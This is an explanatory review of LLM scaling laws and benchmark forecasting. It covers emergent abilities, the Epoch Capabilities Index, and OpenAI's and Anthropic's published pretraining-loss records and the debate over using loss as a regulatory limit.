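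Because the curve is S-shaped, the same drop in loss can raise accuracy by different amounts. For example, on a four-option test with the invented constants b = 0.25, a = 0.70, k = −10 and L₀ = 1, a 0.14 drop in loss from 1.07 to 0.93 raises accuracy from 48% to 72%. An equal drop from 1.50 to 1.36 raises it from 25.5% to 26.9%, a gain too small to tell from noise on most benchmarks. The constants are also specific to one benchmark, so a developer has to fit them again for the next one.

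Researchers use loss to predict benchmark performance because it lets them compare models with different combinations of size and training data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models with the same loss tended to get the same scores, even when their parameter and token counts differed. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points to models with nearly identical loss and substantially different scores.

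### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, leave loss out and fit accuracy to compute. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. When they held the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20, a power law described the negative logarithm of accuracy, Q:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

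On multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The values of A and α vary by benchmark.

This formula also gives an S-shape. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. If Q starts at 0.25%, it then rises to 5%, 22%, 47%, 69% and 83%. The gains are small at first, largest in the middle and smaller again near the top, even though the same law applies throughout.

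To test the formula, the team fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on the worst benchmark, GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In a comparison of the two methods, the direct formula had a mean relative error of 2.0%, while the two-step method had an error of 6.4% with a logistic curve and 6.7% with a straight line.

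Krajewski and colleagues think the two-step method does worse because its errors compound. For example, in the steep middle of the invented curve above, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss moves the predicted accuracy by 3.5 points. Chance changed the loss by about 0.02 in Kaplan and colleagues' runs.

The team also fitted a version for other ratios of tokens to parameters, which is the Chinchilla formula with −ln Q in place of loss and without the constant E:

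$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The predictor always gives a higher predicted score to the larger of two models trained on the same amount of data. Its relative error on held-out runs was 6.4%.

The team fitted the compute law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They found that extrapolation was reliable only above a certain level of compute, which differed by benchmark. When they trained models on C4, a collection of general web text, instead of their own mix of web text, code and maths, scores on code and maths stayed at chance. All the results come from models that shared one recipe and had not gone through post-training.

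### Sudden jumps in ability

Forecasts from small models only work if the small models' scores give some indication of how larger models will perform. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases where they apparently did not. The paper defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the small models' trend would not have predicted it.

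Arithmetic is the best-known example of a skill that improves abruptly with model size. OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported a large jump in arithmetic accuracy between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3. The largest model usually got three-digit problems right and solved a significant fraction of problems with four or five digits. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern on MMLU. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored well above chance. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance at every size, and only Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored above it.

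Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Many of these tests give credit only if the whole answer is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets an answer of n tokens entirely right with probability pⁿ. For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Probability of getting all ten right |
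|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The exact-match score stays low when per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the largest improvement in the table, but it climbs from 35% to 90% with the much smaller rise from 0.90 to 0.99. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers gave partial credit on addition problems, the models got more digits right as they grew, with no sudden jump.

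The same arithmetic may explain part of Krajewski and colleagues' result. If an answer has n tokens and the loss per token is L, the probability Q of getting the whole answer right is e^(−nL), so −ln Q equals nL. If the loss on the answer's tokens falls as a power law, −ln Q does too. Krajewski and colleagues don't offer an explanation, and this one applies only to tests that require an exact answer.

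Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this argument. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests, they found that loss on the correct answer was already falling at model sizes where accuracy was still flat. But they called the metric an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appear on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

Du, Zeng and colleagues pressed that objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They scored models at many points in training on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, using accuracy and two continuous measures: the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three measures stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then improved.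 The team concluded that continuous metrics can't remove the tipping point. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of model size, as one found only in models with lower loss.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo make a good case that strict scoring makes gradual progress look like a jump on tests such as addition. Du and colleagues show that strict scoring doesn't explain every jump. Neither result helps a developer predict a large model's score from only the accuracies of small models, all close to chance.

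The size at which an ability appears also depends on the training recipe. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, while a 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better with less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and design changes as possible reasons. Models can now beat chance on MMLU with much less training compute. Qwen2.5's half-billion-parameter base model scores 47.5, compared with 25 for guessing, after about 5 × 10²² FLOP of training. The models that Wei and colleagues found clearly above chance had used 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

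*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gets information from models that score zero by adding hints of varying strength to each question. Accuracy rises smoothly with hint strength, even in models that can't solve any of the original questions. Researchers can then fit accuracy as a function of both compute and hint strength, and set hint strength to zero to forecast a larger model's score on the original test. In the paper's main example, a curve fitted only to the unhinted scores predicted too high a score.

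### Why wrong options matter in multiple choice

A multiple-choice answer needs only one token, so the argument about long answers doesn't apply. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found a different reason why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A model assigns a probability to each option, and the most probable one is taken as its answer. Loss on the correct option depends only on that option's probability, but accuracy also depends on whether any wrong option is more probable.

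Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. Its loss on the correct answer is 0.92 however it divides the other 0.6. The model answers correctly if it divides the 0.6 evenly, because each wrong option gets 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option.

A larger model can assign more probability to the correct answer than a smaller model does, yet get wrong a question that the smaller model gets right. A model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, not just the listed options, so each option may get only a little. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.05 and 0.06. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but chooses the wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect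 options typically rise together as compute grows, because a better model also learns which wrong answers are plausible.

They measured the effect with five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' scores followed training compute, using the log-probability of the correct option and then the measures derived from it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 with the log-probability. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the correct option's probability by the total probability of all the options. Converting to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The order was the same in most other combinations of family and benchmark.

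Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out the fluctuations in probability among wrong options, because accuracy isn't a simple sum of probabilities. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes nothing on most questions but flips the result on others. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so using it doesn't solve the problem. This slightly weakens Du and colleagues' case, because their Brier scores, though continuous, still mixed progress on the correct answer with changes in the wrong ones.

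A better forecast would have to predict the probability that a model assigns to each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think this may be possible, but they found that the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one.

### Predictable scaling on 18 of 46 tasks

Lourie and colleagues set out to learn how common these problems are. They took results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks, plotted each task's accuracy against the models' loss, and sorted the plots by eye. On 18 tasks, or 39%, performance improved steadily enough for a simple curve to fit. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

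- **Inverse.** Accuracy falls as loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic.** Accuracy switches between rising and falling.
- **Noisy.** Accuracy rises but varies widely around the trend.
- **Trendless.** Accuracy is flat, or too noisy to show a direction.
- **Breakthrough.** Accuracy is flat, rises abruptly and then levels off.

Better models get better scores on more than 39% of tasks, since accuracy also rises in the noisy and breakthrough groups. In those two groups, the size of the gain is hard to predict.

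The text used to measure loss can change how loss appears to relate to benchmark performance. Lourie and colleagues compared models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on either C4 or RedPajama, a mixed collection that includes code. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching between the two texts reversed which training data looked better. This is probably because training on code lowers a model's loss on code without helping much with everyday English.

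Small details of a test can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that also appeared in a study by Magnusson and colleagues, and highlighted three with clearly different trends. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in the other. The two studies used different numbers of answer options for this task, and different prompts and model designs. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A gap between two similar models can disappear in the same way.

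Krajewski and colleagues' good results are compatible with this. They used one recipe, fixed the ratio of tokens to parameters when fitting the compute law, and left out scores near chance. They also studied twelve popular benchmarks, while the 46 tasks included some odder ones from BIG-Bench. Trends are also clearer for averages over many tasks than for single tasks, as Gadre and colleagues reported.

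### Forecasts that use other test scores

Developers can predict much more if they know how a model does on other tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on a standard set of benchmarks. This method looks for a few underlying scales that reproduce most of the differences in a table of scores. One scale accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%. The main scale is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, much like a capability index, which merges many scores into one. The other two emphasise reasoning and programming.

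Within a family f, a model's position S on these scales rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute:

$$S \approx \theta_f \ln C + \nu_f$$

For the main scale, R² was above 0.9 in each family with a consistent recipe. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some families get more capability from the same compute. The same sigmoid curve links S to the score on a new benchmark for all families.

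Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. With so many models, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the team could often forecast where scores would start rising quickly from models that scored only slightly above chance. Training compute alone gave much worse forecasts, probably because the same amount of compute yields different levels of capability in different model families. They also preregistered their predictions, which held up for later models such as Llama 3.1 405B.

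This is strong evidence that models' abilities are correlated, but the forecasts rely on test scores as well as size. A developer who knows only the parameter counts of its own model and a rival's can't use the method. Within a single model family, the same equation can forecast performance from compute.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%. The team, which includes all three researchers who wrote the study of 46 tasks, trained a small neural network on the records of earlier runs and gave up looking for one formula for every task. The network's inputs are the model's accuracies so far and its probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens of held-out text. On 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave the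 curves the true later loss rather than a predicted one.

About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that uses past accuracies. The rest came from the token probabilities. Using average loss alongside past accuracies did not improve the predictions. Two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts common words better and the other predicts rare words better.

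Hu and colleagues also tested predictions of which of two differently trained models would finish with the higher score on a task. Given a fifth of the run, their network chose correctly 76.6% of the time and the logistic curves 63.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Many of these pairs were probably close, and the test covered classification tasks, so these accuracies don't directly apply to comparing a large and a small model on free-form answers.

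### The best score a size can reach

Post-training can raise a score a great deal without changing the base model's compute, which complicates these forecasts. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates what developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, instead of what they get on average. It defines this boundary as the score that 98% of post-trained models don't exceed at each level of compute. The data were about 5,000 existing results and new evaluations of more than 2,000 further models. An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute fitted the boundary well. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH.

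On four of the six benchmarks, the boundary barely moved over time. A curve fitted to one period's models also fit the boundary for the next period's models, with coverage within two percentage points of the intended 98%. MATH was the main exception, as newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. The table shows the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model at the start (2022) and end (2026) of the data.

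| Benchmark | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

By the end, a good 13B model scored close to the maximum on MATH, so a larger model could hardly beat it. On MMLU-Pro it was still far from the maximum, and larger models kept a clear lead. MMLU-Pro requires a lot of knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't make up for a smaller base model on tests of this kind. Some of the rise on both tests probably comes from longer pretraining, since a recent 13B model has usually been trained on far more text than an early one.

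Zhang and colleagues also found that, across families, base models with more compute often scored lower than ones with less, while the upper boundary of post-trained models' scores rose much more consistently with compute. More compute raises the score a developer can achieve, but a particular model may fall well short of it. A larger post-trained model could therefore score lower than a smaller one if its developer did a worse job.

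### What a difference in size predicts

The Qwen2.5 scores can be used to test how well model size predicts benchmark performance within one family. Every size was trained on the same amount of text, so compute (C) is proportional to the number of parameters (N), and N can replace C in Krajewski and colleagues' power law. The table shows the results of fitting that law to the four smallest base models, from 0.5B to 7B, and using it to predict the scores of the three largest.

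| Model | MMLU, predicted | MMLU, actual | MATH, predicted | MATH, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 79.2 | 79.7 | 58.6 | 55.6 |
| 32B | 84.3 | 83.3 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| 72B | 88.2 | 86.1 | 73.0 | 62.1 |

On MMLU the predictions are within about 2 points, even for a model ten times larger than any in the fit. On MATH they are too high by 3, 9 and 11 points, possibly because the larger models had no more text to learn from than the smaller ones. In the version of the law with separate terms for size and data, the data term stays the same as the model grows, which limits the gain. GPQA has no trend to fit because three of the four small models score at chance.

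The predicted order is correct on both MMLU and MATH, but the predicted amounts are wrong on MATH. Size alone can predict little more than the order. If two models come from the same version of a family, one is several times larger than the other, and the smaller one scores clearly above chance and well below the ceiling on a test, the larger one will probably score higher. To predict by how much, a developer needs scores from several sizes on that same test.

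The prediction becomes unreliable for models of neighbouring sizes. For example, Qwen2.5's 32B model scores higher than its 72B model on GPQA. For models from different families, a few benchmark scores predict performance better than parameter counts do.

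## What changes from one model version to the next

Within one version of a family, models differ mostly in size. From one version to the next, the developer may have changed any of five things, and has usually changed several at once:

- Size: the new model can have more parameters than the old one, or fewer.
- Data: it can read more text, cleaner text or a different mix, such as a larger share of code.
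- Training algorithm: a better optimizer, schedule or network design can reach a lower loss with the same compute.
- Post-training: the developer can keep the same base model and train it differently afterwards, for example with much more reinforcement learning.
- Thinking time: reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a model that writes more of them often scores higher.

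"Larger" describes only a model's size, while "newer" describes its release date and leaves open which of the five changed. The loss formula gives a reason to expect a larger model to predict text better when the data are equal, but it has no term for release date. Newer models tend to be better mainly because developers keep improving their methods and rarely release a version that does worse on their own tests.

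Often the release date is the only information available for comparing versions, because the leading closed developers don't publish parameter counts. Outsiders estimate a model's size from what it costs to run and how many tokens per second it produces. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow takes this method from the research group Epoch AI and extends it to OpenAI's o1 and o3. These estimates are rough because prices include a profit margin and speed depends on the hardware.

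A model's release date is also a poor guide to its size. In *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) described a year in which the leading laboratories released smaller models with surprisingly strong performance instead of much bigger ones. In a message that Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model. For comparison, 10²⁶ FLOP is about 13 times the pretraining compute of Qwen2.5's 72B model. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

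### A scale for comparing versions

Single benchmarks are a poor way to follow progress over several years. A test that separated the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, and a test that separates the models of 2026 would have given nearly all the earlier ones zero. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets around this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

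$$\text{score}_{m,b} \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Epoch AI fits all the values together. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if no single benchmark suits both.

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 would score 2%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 88%. A model at 170 would score 98% and one at 180 almost 100%. Those last two scores barely differ, so the fit has to use harder benchmarks to distinguish the two models.

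Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gap of 10 points is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The index has the weaknesses of the benchmarks behind it. Developers can train towards popular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Old scores can shift slightly whenever new results enter the fit. A single number also hides differences between subjects. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. In software engineering, Fable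 led by 167 to 164.

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, also from Epoch AI, reports that developers began using more compute per answer, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so the trend can't show how much each contributed. One of the four measures in that analysis, built from a set of programming tasks called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

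Two pairs of models show the combined effect of extra training and longer answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and built its reasoning model R1 on the same base a month later. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a gain of almost 7 points. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B in July 2025, one that reasons before answering, which scores 144.8, and one that doesn't, which scores 139.0. Neither pair separates the effect of the extra training from that of the longer answers, because the training teaches the model to use the extra tokens.

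Even models with the same version number can differ widely. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, GPT-5.5 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7, a spread larger than a year of progress at the frontier. Some entries in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* therefore include the setting as well as the model name, as in "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)" and "o3-mini (high)". A developer who collects answers from a new model with its thinking switched off may get worse answers than the model's published score suggests.

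Progress also sped up at different times at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that only OpenAI's models followed the faster trend of 2024, and that Anthropic's trend roughly doubled only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores fit this account. Anthropic's best model gained 8 points in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, and 12.5 points in the next six and a half months, up to Claude Fable 5. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later, while others have attributed the later speed-up to AI agents helping with AI research. If nostalgebraist is right, two models released in the same month by different companies could be at different stages of the same change, which makes release dates even less useful for comparing families.

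### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The index reflects everything that goes into an answer, while pretraining loss measures only the base model. Until late 2026, the leading developers rarely published their pretraining loss. In November 2026 Pachocki released OpenAI's figures, going back to GPT-3.5, partly for regulatory reasons. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

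The test text is held-out code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company knows is not on the web. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI staff who joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code).

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Later models have gone below 0.8, and OpenAI says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to a geometric average probability for the right token of 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76. The increases are small compared with the change in what the models can do because a program contains thousands of tokens, many of them trivial to predict, and the average hides improvement on the few that are hard.

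Almost all of the recent fall in loss came in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, differ little in loss. But they are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index, at 126.2 and 153.3, so ranking them by loss would miss most of the progress between them. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

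### METR's analysis of the 2026 acceleration

Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The average probability of the right token rose by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% a year at the later one.

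Under the loss formula, a steady increase in compute lowers loss by a little less each year, so it would not make loss fall faster over time. Suppose a model is 0.40 above the lowest possible loss and its developer quadruples compute every year. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, loss falls by 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05 over the next three years. To make loss fall faster, the developer has to increase compute more quickly than before, improve its data or algorithms, or make the training text more like the test text.

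The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts it at between four and ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Two joined lines have four adjustable values (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break), which is a lot for so few models. The earlier slope also averages very different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then hardly moved for nearly three years except in GPT-4.5. A line that started at GPT-4 would be flatter, which would make the change in 2026 look even sharper.

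OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of held-out text is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Ord also objects that recent models train with more emphasis on code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the break in the trend than a sudden change in research. It argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. On this account, a model called Spud, from around March 2026, combined two years of accumulated research, and OpenAI could then use computing power that it had not been able to use well before. The break would therefore be a delayed improvement arriving all at once, and the average over the whole period would predict future progress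 better than the steep part. gw does not claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

The published record plots loss against release date, which isn't enough to determine why loss fell. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, extra compute would explain the fall, but if they lay below it, OpenAI would have found better data or methods, or trained on text closer to the test.

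The capability index did not rise faster when the loss began to fall. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the score rose from 153.3 to 161.1, or about 13 points a year, close to the trend since 2024. METR's own capability index showed no change in trend either. In a note of 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a hypothesis, which Techkoll summarises. Benchmark scores depend on how well a model predicts text and how well it uses additional output tokens to work on a problem, and models differ in both. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mainly in prediction in 2026, the scores could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then fell. Nobody has yet measured the two factors separately for these models. METR says that its notes go through less review than its research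 reports.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, responded on 4 December 2026 by publishing the company's own loss curve. In his post, he agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but argued against relying on it alone, because reinforcement learning had greatly increased capability while hardly changing loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the examples below. The AECI is a variant of Epoch AI's index, and "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is an informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

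| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 140 | 141.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 to 129.4 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

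The two indexes differ by a point or two but rank the models in the same order. The three Sonnet models gained 10 to 12 points in eight months with almost no change in loss, the same pattern as from GPT-4o to o3.

GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3, giving the right token about 2.6% more probability on average, but scored about 10 points lower. The models came out within two months of each other in early 2025. OpenAI had given o3 extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, while GPT-4.5 answered without long reasoning. Loss would have been a poor guide for a developer choosing between them to answer difficult maths problems.

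Loss still matters, because a lower loss gives later training more to work with. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5 has a loss similar to GPT-4.5's, yet its index score is 158.7, which is 21 points higher. GPT-4.5 therefore scored low more because OpenAI had done little with the base model's abilities than because such a base couldn't support a higher score.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses can't be compared. Each company measures loss on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict because it is more repetitive or follows stricter conventions. Their tokenizers may also differ. If a model's total loss over a file is 200, its average loss per token is 0.80 with a tokenizer that cuts the file into 250 tokens and 1.00 with one that cuts it into 200. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would correct for the tokenizers. The companies would still need to test on the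 same code, but neither can share its test code widely without spoiling it as a test.

According to oaoage, only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even that takes some care because loss on easy text has less room to fall. METR finds that Anthropic's loss, like OpenAI's, seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear for Anthropic, partly because its loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

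Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit, because developers can change it by altering the training mix or the test format. A cap on loss would also encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier way to make models more capable. In Lorica's account of the post, Anthropic adds that developers could use the time under a cap to find better training methods. Anthropic proposes tracking several measures at once, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

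### Improvement at a fixed loss or size

How much do newer models improve for reasons other than better prediction? The best estimate comes from Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Because open models can be downloaded, Ivanov could measure the loss of every base model on the same text, published after all the models' training data, and correct for their tokenizers. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov then fitted each model's ECI score to two things, its base model's loss and its release date:

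$$\text{ECI} \approx a + b \times \text{loss} + 6.9 \times \text{years}$$

The fit explained 90% of the variation in scores. When two models' base models predict text equally well, the one released a year later scores 6.9 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so 52% of that progress occurred at a fixed loss. Ivanov got similar results when measuring loss on code, web text or other material, which weakens Ord's objection to using code, at least for open models.

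The estimate excludes the gain from introducing reasoning, which accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3, because all 19 models already reason before answering. It may also not apply to closed models, for which Ivanov cites a frontier trend of 16.6 points a year, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's own analysis. Ivanov also cautions that a cap on loss would lead developers to look harder for gains elsewhere.

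Improvement at a fixed number of parameters is easier to see. In 2024 Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed the "densing law", which concerns capability per parameter, or density. They calculated a model's density by estimating how many parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, then dividing by its actual parameter count. A 4B model that performs like an 8B reference model has a density of 2. They found that the highest density among open models doubled roughly every three months.

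Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, scores 113.6 on Epoch AI's index, and Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, scores 116.3. Their uncertainty intervals overlap, so the two are best treated as equal. Llama 3 8B therefore matched the older model nine months later with about a ninth of the parameters, a reduction of slightly more than three halvings.

A new model can be more capable per parameter without being much more capable per unit of compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion, so pretraining took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for the first and about 8 × 10²³ for the second. Most of the apparent efficiency gain came from overtraining the smaller model, so it doesn't show that Meta had learned to train with much less compute.

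Researchers account for better methods by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. tmychow's estimate of what to expect from GPT-4.5 assumes that efficiency improves fourfold each year, so two years of better methods would be equivalent to 16 times the compute. The result is sensitive to the assumed rate, since a threefold improvement each year would give a factor of 9 over the same period.

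Because of these gains, a rule that prefers the larger model can fail badly when the models come from different versions. Qwen3-235B-A22B, released in April 2025, scores 139.6 on the index. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released a year later with about a seventh of the total and active parameters, scores 145.0, and the intervals don't overlap. A size-based label would mark the older, weaker model's answers as chosen.

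### Newer versions that do worse

A rule that prefers the newer model also has exceptions. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 6 points below GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released six months earlier, because the later model is a fast one that spends less effort on each answer. Comparing like with like avoids this kind of mistake. Anthropic's Sonnet models all occupy the same middle position in its range, and each has scored higher than the one before:

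| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 139.7 to 143.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 142.3 | 139.5 to 143.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | 145.2 to 148.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 152.2 | 149.9 to 154.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 155.9 | 153.2 to 157.9 |

The gains from one version to the next vary a lot. Sonnet 4 is practically level with 3.7, while Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 are clearly better than their predecessors. Scores in other model lines have sometimes fallen slightly. xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 152.1 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149.2 in April, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 144.6 to 143.0 and then 145.8 over three releases in 2025. The intervals overlap in each case, so the drops could be noise.

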